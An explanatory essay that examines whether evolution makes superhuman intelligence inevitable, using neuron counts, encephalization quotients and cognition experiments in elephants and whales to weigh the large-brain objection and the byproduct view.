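# Whether evolution makes superhuman intelligence inevitable: large-brained animals and the byproduct view of human intelligence

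## The argument and the terms it uses

Biologists disagree about whether anything like human intelligence was bound to evolve. The inevitability argument is that evolution tends towards intelligence, so human-level and later superhuman intelligence had to appear. A common reply, the large-brain objection, is that elephants and whales have larger brains than humans but are not superhumanly intelligent, so brain power alone does not produce such intelligence. Some people who make this objection also call human intelligence contingent, meaning that it depended on particular past events and could easily have failed to evolve. They may also hold the byproduct view, which is that all or much of human intelligence is a side effect of selection for something else.

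### The inevitability argument

The biological case rests on convergent evolution, the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera eyes, although their last common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2022) argues that such cases are so common that the evolution of "something like a human" is inevitable. He thinks even mass extinctions change only the timing. If the asteroid had missed the Earth 66 million years ago, he argues, a cooling climate would still have favoured warm-blooded mammals over reptiles, and dexterous primates with growing brains would eventually have made tools. He thinks the impact brought this forward by about 50 million years.

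Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, used Conway Morris's fossil work to argue the opposite. *Inevitable Humans*, an essay in the journal *Zygon*, quotes Gould: "Almost every interesting event of life's history falls into the realm of contingency."

The argument also comes from writing about technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and holds that both speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better methods for building the next. The first cells took billions of years to appear, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Once a species could make technology, he argues, the process moved from DNA to machines, which will surpass human intelligence.

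Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. When separate lineages face similar problems, natural selection tends to find similar solutions.
2. Intelligence solves problems that many lineages face, and a path of small, useful improvements leads from simple nervous systems up to the human level.
3. Given enough time, some lineage was therefore bound to reach the human level.
4. The process that raised intelligence that far does not stop there. It carries on, either in brains or in the technology that brains build.
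5. Superhuman intelligence was therefore bound to follow.

People who discuss this argument often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The claims are that evolution would reach human-level intelligence again, that it would go past that level, and that its success shows engineers will do both.

The fact that human-level intelligence evolved once is weak evidence that it would evolve again, on a rerun of Earth's history or on a similar planet. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, contrast two possible worlds. In the first, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path leads up from primitive nervous systems, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops it. Anyone who evolved in either world would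 look back on a history in which intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places where observers evolved can be observed. Convergence matters to the argument because it provides evidence, such as an octopus's abilities, that human existence did not guarantee we would find.

Someone could accept that evolution reliably produces human-level intelligence and still doubt that it goes further. Natural selection favors traits that aid reproduction, and intelligence has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom list higher energy use and slower maturation among them, and add that in a very deadly environment animals die before much learning can help them. A lineage might stop becoming more intelligent wherever the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* also raises the possibility of a physical limit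 on what neurons can do. Conway Morris argues only that something like a human is inevitable.

Shulman and Bostrom trace the claim about engineers to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and they spell out its premises: evolution produced human intelligence; if it did, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution; if it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers; and if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise, are willing to grant the last, and think the middle two need careful scrutiny. They also point out that someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary premises, since sufficiently clever people could solve even a problem that blind evolution would almost never solve. Machines could therefore reach and pass the human level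 even if human intelligence was a fluke. Similarly, *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) estimates the computing time needed to repeat evolution but leaves open whether human-like intelligence was contingent in nature.

### The large-brain objection

The objection also has steps, and they are not equally good.

1. If brain power alone produced intelligence, any animal with more of it than humans have would be more intelligent than humans.
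2. Elephants and the largest whales have more of it. Their brains are heavier, and the African elephant's contains about three times as many neurons.
3. Elephants and whales are not more intelligent than humans.
4. So brain power alone does not produce human-level intelligence, let alone anything higher.
5. Something else must therefore contribute to human intelligence, such as a particular brain architecture or selection for particular abilities.
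6. Human intelligence was therefore an accident, and nothing made it bound to appear.

The first five lines follow if the premises are true, but the sixth does not. A horse has far more muscle than a sparrow but cannot fly, so muscle power is not sufficient for flight; an animal also needs wings. It would be wrong to conclude from this that flight was an accident, because insects, birds and bats each evolved it separately. To get from "computing power is not sufficient" to "human intelligence was an accident", a critic has to add that the missing ingredient is rare, or that selection does not favour it. The byproduct view is one attempt to supply that premise. Elephants and whales by themselves give it only modest support, because they show that a big brain does not guarantee the missing ingredient, but not how often that ingredient would evolve.

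The second line of the argument also has a problem, because "more brain power" could mean a heavier brain, more neurons overall, more neurons in one region, or a larger brain relative to body size. Each measure ranks the animals differently. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* sets out the usual defence of neuron counts, which is that most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum and perhaps should not count. If only cortical neurons count, humans are well ahead and the elephant is no longer a counterexample. Judging this defence requires some knowledge of anatomy.

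### Neurons and the regions that hold them

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Glia are cells that support and insulate neurons. In *All brains are made of this*, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2014) describe neurons as the smallest separable units of information processing in the brain, which is the main reason for counting them. A neuron count is only a proxy for processing power, because two brains with equal counts can differ in how many synapses each neuron has, how the neurons connect and how fast signals travel.

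The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian forebrain, and mammals rely on it for perception, planning and reasoning. Most of it is neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in six layers and in vertical columns. Anatomists use the wider term pallium for the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals and its counterpart in birds. A bird's pallium has clusters of neurons instead of layers and columns, according to AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and biologists still debate how much of the neocortex and the avian pallium comes from structures it already had. However, the most common type of neuron in the mammalian cortex is also common in the avian pallium.

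The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is dense with small neurons, mostly granule cells, and is important for coordinating movement. Researchers once thought it did little else, but they have since found that it plays some part in human cognition, so leaving it out of a neuron count altogether is disputable. One reason to leave it out, or at least to discount it, is that a cerebral neuron uses roughly ten times as much energy as a cerebellar one, according to AI Impacts. Most neurons in a bird's brain are in the forebrain, but mammals have so many in the cerebellum that most are outside the forebrain, so a mammal's whole-brain total doesn't tell us much about its cortex.

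### How researchers count neurons

Good counts of cortical neurons are recent. As late as 2005, Roth and Dicke wrote in *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* that humans have only marginally more of these neurons than whales and elephants. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) then reported in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as the human cortex. Nobody can count billions of cells one by one, so all these figures are estimates from samples, and most come from two methods.

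The isotropic fractionator is a method for counting the cells in brain tissue. The researcher grinds chemically preserved tissue in a salt solution with detergent, which breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researcher shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly through a known volume ("isotropic" refers to this evenness), then counts the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, using a slide with a chamber of known size. If the samples average 1,000 nuclei per microlitre and the suspension fills 100,000 microlitres, the tissue held 100 million cells. To distinguish neurons from other cells, the researcher labels NeuN, a protein that marks the nuclei of neurons. If 40% of the nuclei take the label, 40 million of the cells were neurons. The neuron count misses the large Purkinje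 cells of the cerebellum, which lack NeuN, but there are at least 700 granule cells for each of them, so the error is tiny.

In stereology, the researcher slices the tissue, stains a regular selection of the slices, say every fiftieth, and lays a grid of small counting frames over each. At every frame the researcher focuses down through a fixed depth and counts the cells that come into view, following a rule for cells on the edges so that none is counted twice. The researcher then scales up the count to estimate the total. If the slices are one in fifty, the frames cover a hundredth of each slice's area and the counting depth is half its thickness, the sample is one part in 10,000 of the tissue, and 500 counted cells imply 5 million. The method preserves the shape and position of each cell, which grinding destroys, but it is slow, and uneven tissue can make the estimate inaccurate unless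 the samples are numerous and well spread. Mota and Herculano-Houzel cite comparisons in which the two methods gave similar results, although researchers still disagree about the counts for whales and dolphins.

### The encephalization quotient

Before such counts existed, the favourite way of dealing with large animals was to correct for body size. The neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed the encephalization quotient, or EQ, in 1973. It is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass one would expect in a mammal of that body mass:

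EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams.

The exponent 2/3 relates surface area to volume in bodies of the same shape. With this exponent, expected brain mass grows more slowly than body mass, so an animal twice as heavy should have a brain only about 1.6 times as large. An EQ of 1 means the brain is exactly as large as the formula predicts.

For a human of 70 kg, 70,000^(2/3) is about 1,700, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 204 g. An actual brain of 1,350 g is 6.6 times that, or about 7. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined an African elephant brain of 4,619 g. If the elephant weighed 5,000 kg, its expected brain mass is 0.12 × 5,000,000^(2/3), or about 3,510 g. The ratio is 1.3, which is also the figure they quote for the species. On this measure, humans are far ahead of every other animal and the elephant scores close to the walrus,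 the camel and the squirrel, which seems to remove the best example supporting the large-brain objection.

The inputs call for some caution, though. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* lists an African elephant with a brain of 4,927 g and a body of only 3,185 kg. Jerison's formula gives 1.9 for that animal, but the table has 1.67. Published values differ partly because researchers weighed different animals. The choice of formula can also change the result, since researchers have proposed exponents other than 2/3, as *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus* acknowledges.

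More seriously, EQ ranks primates wrongly. Capuchins, small monkeys of Central and South America, have higher EQs than great apes, yet the apes behave more flexibly and do better on cognitive tests. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* reports that gibbons also score above chimpanzees, and that a few prosimians, the group that includes lemurs, score above gorillas. Body mass is in the denominator of EQ, so if a lineage doubles its body mass and keeps the same size brain, its EQ falls by more than a third, even if the animals are no less able. In the pig study, one-day-old piglets have an EQ of 2.42, close to the 2.48 it lists for a chimpanzee, while adult pigs have an EQ of 0.38, though pigs presumably don't lose most of their intelligence as they grow up.

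In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared non-human primates and found that overall brain size predicted cognitive ability better than EQ did. That result cannot simply be extended to all mammals, because elephants would then outrank humans, which was the original puzzle. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that comparisons across very different groups can mislead, because a single curve through them can look regular even when different mechanisms produce the pattern in each group. Roth and Dicke concluded that the number of cortical neurons and the speed at which nerves conduct signals track intelligence better than brain size or EQ.

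### What "intelligence" means across species

All these comparisons assume that animals can be ranked by intelligence, which is harder than ranking them by brain weight. Jerison (1985), in *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization*, wrote that a century of research had produced no consensus on what animal intelligence is. He suggested that extra processing capacity supports different behaviours in different species, so one should speak of "intelligences (in the plural)".

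Researchers mean several things by "intelligence". Comparative psychologists test it by setting animals problems. During the First World War, Wolfgang Köhler hung fruit out of reach of chimpanzees, and they stacked boxes to get it. Behavioural ecologists care more about how well an animal solves the problems of its own habitat. Others look for flexibility, the ability to come up with something new. Green herons in widely separated places, for example, have discovered that they can lure fish by dropping an object into the water. Some study social skill, and even fish do fairly well at this. Scientific American describes work by Redouan Bshary's team on cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish. Bystander fish spent more time near cleaners that they had watched cooperating.

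If species that did well in one of these abilities also did well in the others, one could rank species on a single scale. Primates seem to fit this pattern, at least roughly. AI Impacts reports a 2011 study by Reader and colleagues, who counted published reports of tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in the wild. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.7 with results from laboratory tests. Outside the primates, the evidence for a general factor behind these abilities is thin and somewhat conflicting. Few birds have been given the same tests as one another, and even fewer have been given the same tests as a primate. Differences in bodies and temperament also make species harder to compare. For example, a task designed for hands is a poor test of an animal with flippers.

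The inevitability argument depends on a broad sense of "superhuman intelligence". Shulman and Bostrom define human-level machine intelligence as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and the same standard can apply to animals. A dolphin that finds fish by echolocation does something no unaided human can do, but that alone does not make it superhumanly intelligent. The standard favours humans because humans chose the domains of interest.

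## The elephant: three times as many neurons, mostly in the cerebellum

The best neuron count for an elephant comes from half of one brain. Wildlife managers in Zimbabwe killed an adult male African elephant in a planned cull, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cut the right half of its brain into 381 pieces and put each through the isotropic fractionator. Doubling the results gave these totals for the whole brain, which weighed 4,619 g, about three times as much as a human one:

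| Part of the brain | Elephant neurons | Human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion (2.2%) | 16.3 billion (19%) |
| Cerebellum | 251 billion (97.5%) | about 69 billion (80%) |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion (0.3%) | 0.7 billion (1%) |
| Whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |

The elephant's cortex weighs 2,848 g, more than twice as much as a human's, but it has fewer neurons because they are less densely packed. Its grey matter, the part of the cortex that contains the cell bodies, has 3,661 neurons per milligram, compared with 21,450 in humans. Glia and other non-neuronal cells are about as dense in the elephant as in other mammals, so Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that the elephant's cortical neurons are unusually large, with long branches that fill the space between cell bodies. The elephant's cerebellum weighs less than its cortex, at 1,172 g, but has about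 214,000 neurons per milligram, nearly 60 times the density of the cortical grey matter.

For each neuron in its cortex, the elephant has about 45 in its cerebellum. The average in the other mammals the team had counted was about 4, and the highest group average, in the group that includes shrews and moles, was about 7. Elephants belong to the Afrotheria, along with manatees, hyraxes and golden moles. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* gives counts for five smaller members of the group, whose cerebella hold 66% of their neurons on average, so the elephant did not simply inherit its proportions. Its cortex has about as many neurons as expected for an afrotherian cortex of that mass, so the change was in the cerebellum.

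The count comes from half of one brain, which is a very small sample, but another elephant would need nearly three times as many cortical neurons to match a human. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (Shah, Heise and colleagues, 2025) lists adult African elephant brains from 3,730 g to 9,000 g. The brain whose neurons were counted weighed 5,250 g with its membranes and fluid, fairly close to the male average of 5,603 g. Even the 9,000 g brain, which earlier researchers excluded as an outlier, would have just under 10 billion cortical neurons if its proportions and neuron density were the same. In 1987 the anatomist Haug multiplied the density of neurons in an elephant's cortex by the cortex's volume and got 7 to 8 billion, still less than half the human figure. The cortical count therefore looks fairly reliable, but Haug's study was about the cortex, so it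 can't be used to check the count of 251 billion neurons in the cerebellum.

### Why the cerebellum is so large

The cerebellum's wiring suggests what the extra neurons might do. Fibres from elsewhere in the brain spread signals across a huge number of granule cells, each of which combines four or five inputs. The granule cells connect to Purkinje cells, which send out the results. A human Purkinje cell receives about a million of these connections and learns which patterns of activity come just before an important event, such as an error in a movement, so that it can help correct the movement in time. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, compare the whole circuit to a "high-capacity learning engine". In the standard theory, having many granule cells helps the circuit tell similar patterns apart.

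An elephant's trunk would give such a circuit plenty to learn. It has no bones or joints, so it can bend anywhere along its length. According to *The functional anatomy of elephant trunk whiskers*, it has about 40,000 muscles, compared with 600 to 700 in the whole human body, and the nerve that carries its sense of touch is much thicker than the elephant's optic nerve. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the demands of moving the trunk and sensing with it drove the growth of the cerebellum, though they call this speculation.

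The facial nucleus, a cluster of brainstem neurons that controls the trunk's muscles, has about 63,000 neurons in African elephants and 54,000 in Asian ones, more than in any other land animal, according to *Elephant trunk tip musculature reflects species differences in grasping behavior*. African elephants have two finger-like tips on the trunk and often pinch objects between them, while Asian elephants have one and tend to wrap the trunk around things. Shah and colleagues found that the cerebellum makes up 22.3% of the brain in African elephants and 19.1% in Asian ones, and suggest that finer control of the trunk tip may be part of the reason.

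That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the cerebellum weighs almost the same in both species (978 g in African elephants and 977 g in Asian ones). The percentages differ because the rest of the Asian elephant's brain is heavier. With only two species, nobody can separate the effect of the trunk tip from the effects of their other differences. A flexible limb doesn't always require a cerebellum, either. Diedrichsen and McDougle point out that an octopus controls eight arms without one.

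The other possible explanation is infrasound, the very low calls that elephants use to communicate. Toothed whales and echolocating bats also have unusual vocal systems and relatively large cerebella, which might suggest a link. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues rejected it because the bats have a small cortex, which makes an ordinary cerebellum look large. Their finding removes one of the comparisons that suggested the link, but it is no test of the idea in elephants. Neither explanation has direct support from recordings of what the elephant's cerebellar neurons respond to.

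### What elephants do in experiments

Most experiments have used captive Asian elephants, but the neuron count came from an African elephant. Shah and colleagues found about 15% more grey matter in Asian elephants than in African ones, so the Asian species may have slightly more cortical neurons.

The most carefully controlled experiment was on cooperation. Plotnik, Lair and colleagues tested six pairs of elephants in Thailand (*Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, 2011). A rope ran around an out-of-reach table of food, with one end for each elephant. If both pulled, the table slid towards them, but if one pulled alone, the rope came loose and neither got any food. The experimenters released one elephant before its partner and trained it to wait, first for 5 seconds and eventually for 25. In 60 further trials, with delays of up to 45 seconds, the six elephants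 released first waited successfully 88% to 97% of the time.

An elephant could do this simply by learning to pull whenever another elephant stood beside it. To check, the experimenters left the partner's end of the rope coiled out of its reach. Four of the five elephants in this analysis pulled significantly less than when the partner could pull too, and one of those four never pulled at all. The sixth elephant, who was not in this analysis, had learned to stand on her end of the rope while her partner pulled. The elephants made 3 to 12 errors while learning to wait, compared with 0 to 28 for chimpanzees in a similar procedure. The elephants therefore learned about as well as chimpanzees that a partner's actions mattered, but Plotnik and colleagues acknowledge that the elephants may not have understood how the apparatus worked.

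The evidence from mirrors is much weaker. In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (2006), Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss gave three females at the Bronx Zoo a mirror nearly 2.5 metres tall. A keeper painted a visible cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, to control for the smell and feel of the paint. One elephant, Happy, touched the visible cross or the skin near it 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, and never touched the invisible one. The other two touched neither cross, and Happy did not repeat the result in later tests. Plotnik and his colleagues reply that many chimpanzees fail too, and that animals lose interest in a mark once they discover it doesn't matter.

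According to *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, only the mirror-test results for chimpanzees, and to a lesser degree orangutans, are generally accepted. The paper also argues that a small fish can recognise itself in a mirror. If so, passing the test does not require a large brain. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, used a test that does not depend on an interest in reflections. Elephants stood on a mat and picked up a stick tied to it, but they could not hand over the stick until they stepped off. They stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they did not need to.

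Elephants' success with tools depends heavily on the task. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (Foerder, Galloway and colleagues, 2011) describes experiments with two adult females and a seven-year-old male, Kandula, at the National Zoo in Washington. None of the three ever used a stick to reach food, although they scratched themselves with sticks and pried at doors. The experimenters then hung fruit overhead and left out objects that the elephants could move and stand on. In 28 sessions, the females never moved theirs. In his seventh session, Kandula rolled a plastic cube under the fruit, stood on it with his front feet and reached the food. The next day he used the cube nine times. He later fetched it from a passageway, where it was out of sight when he entered the yard. When the experimenters took the cube away, he used a tractor tyre instead.

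Foerder and colleagues call this insight, because Kandula had not worked up to the solution by visible trial and error. He already knew how to stand on a tub for examinations, though, and had played with the cube. The researchers think the sticks failed because an elephant finds food with the tip of its trunk, and gripping a stick interferes with smell and touch. Others had suggested that elephants' widely spaced neurons, with their long axons, make processing slow. Kandula's success doesn't rule that out, but it shows that a badly chosen task can make elephants look less able than they are. Elephants handle some tools well. Smithsonian Magazine's *These elephants can use hoses to shower* describes a 2024 study in which an elephant named Mary washed different parts of her body with a hose, while another, Anchali, clamped the hose and stopped the water.

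Memory may be the elephant's strongest ability. In *African elephants have expectations about the locations of out-of-sight family members* (2008), Lucy Bates and colleagues gave wild elephants samples of earth mixed with urine from other females, including relatives they could not have expected at that spot. Their reactions indicated that they could recognise up to 17 females, and possibly up to 30 family members, and kept track of where each one was. In *Long-Term Olfactory Memory in African Elephants* (2023), Hoerner, Lawrenz and colleagues studied two mother-daughter pairs separated in different zoos, one for 2 years and the other for 12. All four elephants recognised their relative from the smell of her dung, though this is a small sample. Chusyd, Ackermans and colleagues (2021), in *Aging*, cite field evidence that elephants can find waterholes more than 100 km away and after more than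 three years.

### Whether cortical neurons explain the gap with humans

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation for human cognitive abilities is the number of neurons in the human cortex. The elephant fits this reasonably well. It has 5.6 billion cortical neurons, fewer than the estimated 8 billion in chimpanzees and 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, but more than the 1 to 3 billion in macaques and baboons. An animal with that many cortical neurons might well cooperate about as well as a chimpanzee and still fall far short of a human.

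The fit is loose, though, because it comes from ranking a few species whose abilities nobody has measured on a common scale. Humans also differ from elephants in other ways, including language and hands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neuron count. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues say they do not know how the species compare in synapses, connections or the cortical areas most involved in planning. A large elephant neuron may also do more work than a small human one, or different work.

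Memory is hard for the theory to explain. The hippocampus, which is essential for remembering places, and the neighbouring amygdala together have about 65 million neurons in elephants and 250 million in humans. Yet Chusyd and colleagues rate elephant memory above that of great apes and possibly of humans. They may be too generous, but elephants do not seem to have the poor memory we would expect from a simple neuron count.

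The cerebellum is a bigger problem for the cortical theory. Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability best tracked the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. The elephant has 256 billion of these neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by that measure elephants should have far greater cognitive ability than humans. Herculano-Houzel had also correctly predicted that the elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than the human one, which counts in favour of the cortical theory. But the elephant count contradicted the earlier version of the theory, which included the cerebellum, so leaving the cerebellum out needs a separate justification.

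The old reason was that the cerebellum only coordinates movement, and for humans this is probably wrong. Diedrichsen and McDougle think most of the human cerebellum has nothing to do with movement. Much of it exchanges signals with parts of the cortex that have no direct role in movement, and brain scans show activity there during tasks involving language, working memory and social understanding. Damage to the cerebellum around birth can severely disrupt the development of language and thought, while in adults the cognitive effects are usually milder than the loss of coordination. This may be because the cerebellum helps set up circuits in the cortex that later work largely without it. There are still dissenters, including the neuroscientist Glickstein, according to *Unique Features of the Human Brainstem and Cerebellum*.

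Herculano-Houzel and colleagues have a better argument about elephants. If cerebellar neurons contribute to thought by working with the cortex, their number should rise and fall with the number of cortical neurons, as it does in most mammals. At the usual ratio of 4.2 cerebellar neurons to each cortical neuron, the elephant would have about 23 billion neurons in its cerebellum. It has about 227 billion more than that, and the extra neurons probably process signals from the brainstem, such as those from the trunk. Counting only the cortex and the expected 23 billion cerebellar neurons gives the elephant about 29 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human total.

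This depends on the surplus neurons having little to do with cognition, which nobody had tested when the team published. They wrote that testing it would require studies of how the elephant's cerebellum connects to its cortex. The sides of the cerebellum are enlarged in elephants as well as in humans, and researchers have linked their expansion in humans to cognition. If even a quarter of the surplus contributed to cognition, the elephant would match humans on the combined count. Anyone who ranks the two species by total neurons, or converts the totals into computing speed, is therefore guessing what those 227 billion cells do.

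## Whales and dolphins: the disputed count of cortical neurons

The elephant is not a counterexample if only cortical neurons are compared. Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) may be harder to explain. A laboratory in Copenhagen estimated that one dolphin species has nearly twice as many cortical neurons as humans. If that is right, this dolphin supports the large-brain objection better than the elephant does, and a high number of cortical neurons can't be what sets humans apart. Other researchers have since used a different method to count the neurons in a whale's brain and found only a fifth of the human number.

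### Estimates from slices of tissue

The Copenhagen laboratory uses stereology, the slice-based method. In 2007 two of its members, Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg, estimated that the minke whale, a small baleen (filter-feeding) whale, has 12.8 billion neurons in its neocortex. *A neurological comparative study of the harp seal* (2010) gave 14.9 billion for the harbour porpoise and 6.1 billion for the seal. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014), Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius give the laboratory's human averages as 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men. The porpoise figure is odd because they list the animal's brain at 413 g, about a third of the weight of a human brain.

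The figure of nearly twice the human number comes from Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. They obtained the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins, from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They cut one half of each brain into slabs 1 cm thick, took small bars of cortex at regular intervals, and sliced a thin section from each of about ten bars. They counted 145 to 230 neurons per animal, inside small frames placed at random on the sections. They then multiplied the density of neurons by the volume of the neocortex. The ten animals averaged 37.2 billion neurons, with a range of 29.1 to 46.3 billion. They estimated the sampling error for each animal at about 8%. They concluded that the number of neocortical neurons does not explain why humans have greater cognitive abilities than cetaceans.

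The orca, or killer whale, is the largest dolphin. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, report that it has more cortical neurons than either pilot whales or humans. Their measurements of one adult female imply a total of about 43 billion:

1. The brain weighed 6,215 g, and 44% of that was cortical grey matter, which makes 2,735 g.
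2. Grey matter weighs about 1.036 g per cubic centimetre, so its volume was 2,640 cubic centimetres, or 2.64 million cubic millimetres.
3. The average density was 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre, and 2.64 million times 16,270 is 43 billion.

The share of grey matter is fairly secure, since an MRI study of a male orca's brain gave 48%. The neuron density is much less secure, because it comes from just four sites, two in each half of the brain, which the team counted in the mid-1980s. It is also a simple average of the densities in six layers of cortex, although the layers differ in thickness. Layer I, the outermost, is thick in cetaceans and nearly empty. In the orca it had 494 neurons per cubic millimetre, while the layer below had 37,165. Giving both layers equal weight makes the average too high.

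This is a mistake, but its effect is too small to matter much. If layer I took up a third of the cortex's thickness and the other five layers shared the rest equally, the total would fall from 43 billion neurons to about 35 billion. It would fall below 5 billion only if layer I filled more than nine-tenths of the cortex.

### The 2025 count of a minke whale

Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) had predicted much lower numbers in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. Whales descend from hoofed land mammals, and the researchers counted neurons in five living members of that group with the isotropic fractionator, a method that grinds up the tissue. The cortex had 293 million neurons in a pig and 1.7 billion in a young giraffe. Larger brains had more neurons but packed them less densely, and the researchers predicted that if whales followed the same pattern, they would have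 fewer cortical neurons than humans.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. Their team included Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who led the elephant count. They took the right half of the brain of an adult male caught by Icelandic whalers, divided the cortex into 148 blocks, and counted the neurons in each. Doubling the results gave 57.5 billion neurons for the whole brain, with only 3.2 billion in the cortex, 54.2 billion in the cerebellum, and 88 million elsewhere.

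The cortex weighed 2,052 g, much more than a human cortex, but its grey matter had only 2,367 neurons per milligram, about a ninth of the human density. As in the elephant, the cerebellum had far more neurons than the size of the cortex would suggest, with 17 for every cortical neuron, compared with about 4 in most mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra neurons may help process sound.

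Ridgway and colleagues combine older measurements of size and density to estimate that a bottlenose dolphin's cerebellum has about a fifth more neurons than a human's. Leaving the cerebellum out of the count therefore matters for dolphins too, even if the low cortical figures are right.

From the hoofed mammals, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues take an equation that relates brain mass in grams to cortical neurons:

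cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass)^0.600

Under this equation, doubling brain mass increases the number of cortical neurons by only about 50%. The equation gives 2.9 billion for the minke whale, close to the 3.2 billion they found, and 4.7 billion for an orca with a brain of 6,052 g. The next table compares these figures with the stereological ones. The predictions for the porpoise and the pilot whale use the Copenhagen laboratory's brain masses in the same equation.

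| Animal | Brain mass in the slice-based work | Cortical neurons, from slices | Cortical neurons, isotropic fractionator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 2,140 g | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion (counted) |
| Harbour porpoise | 413 g | 14.9 billion | 0.9 billion (predicted) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | 37.2 billion | 3.5 billion (predicted) |
| Orca | 6,215 g | about 43 billion | 4.7 billion (predicted) |
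| Human | 1,250–1,400 g | 19–23 billion | 16.3 billion (counted) |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict 2.2 billion cortical neurons for the porpoise, but they use a brain mass of 1,735 g. That mass is probably an error, since Ridgway and colleagues describe the porpoise's brain as a third as large as a bottlenose dolphin's, which weighed 1,559 g in their specimen.

The two methods give roughly the same count of cortical neurons for humans. For cetaceans, the counts differ by a factor of four in the one species both groups have examined, and would differ by a factor of nine or more in the others if the predictions are correct.

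### Whether the stereologists counted too few cells

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg used 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. From an illustration in the 2007 paper, the critics estimate about 20 frames per section, or 240 to 260 frames in total, with less than one neuron per frame on average. They argue that frames this small may or may not contain a neuron, and that a few tiny sites can't represent a large and uneven cortex. Others have suspected the same problem in the porpoise count.

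A count of 215 neurons can support an estimate in the billions, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. This is why a poll of 1,000 people can work for a large country. If the 215 neurons were independent draws, the random error would be about 1/√215, or 7%. In practice it would be larger, because some parts of the cortex are denser than others. If density varied by a third from site to site, sampling ten sites would add an error of about 10%.

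None of this comes close to explaining a fourfold difference. If the whale had 3.2 billion neurons, the counting frames should have contained about 54 neurons instead of 215, and a difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

The pilot whales make chance even less likely as an explanation. Random errors go in both directions, so undersampling should have produced some estimates that were too low. But the estimates for all ten animals were above 29 billion neurons, more than eight times the number that the hoofed-mammal equation predicts. The frames were also reasonably large. Based on their dimensions and the reported density, each held nearly three neurons on average, and about 70 frames were sampled per animal. At the predicted density, Mortensen and colleagues would have counted about 19 neurons per brain, but they counted at least 145 in every one.

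Having many empty frames is not a problem in itself either, because each one counts as zero and brings the average down to where it should be. Walløe and colleagues describe a test in four human brains. They counted 272 to 347 neurons per brain in 409 to 777 frames, which is less than one neuron per frame in every case. They used 14 to 20 sections, not many more than Eriksen and Pakkenberg had. Their average was 19 billion neurons for the cerebrum, while the isotropic fractionator gives about 17 billion for the human brain without its cerebellum. The sparse sampling that the critics object to therefore gave nearly the right answer, or at least nearly the same answer as the critics' own method.

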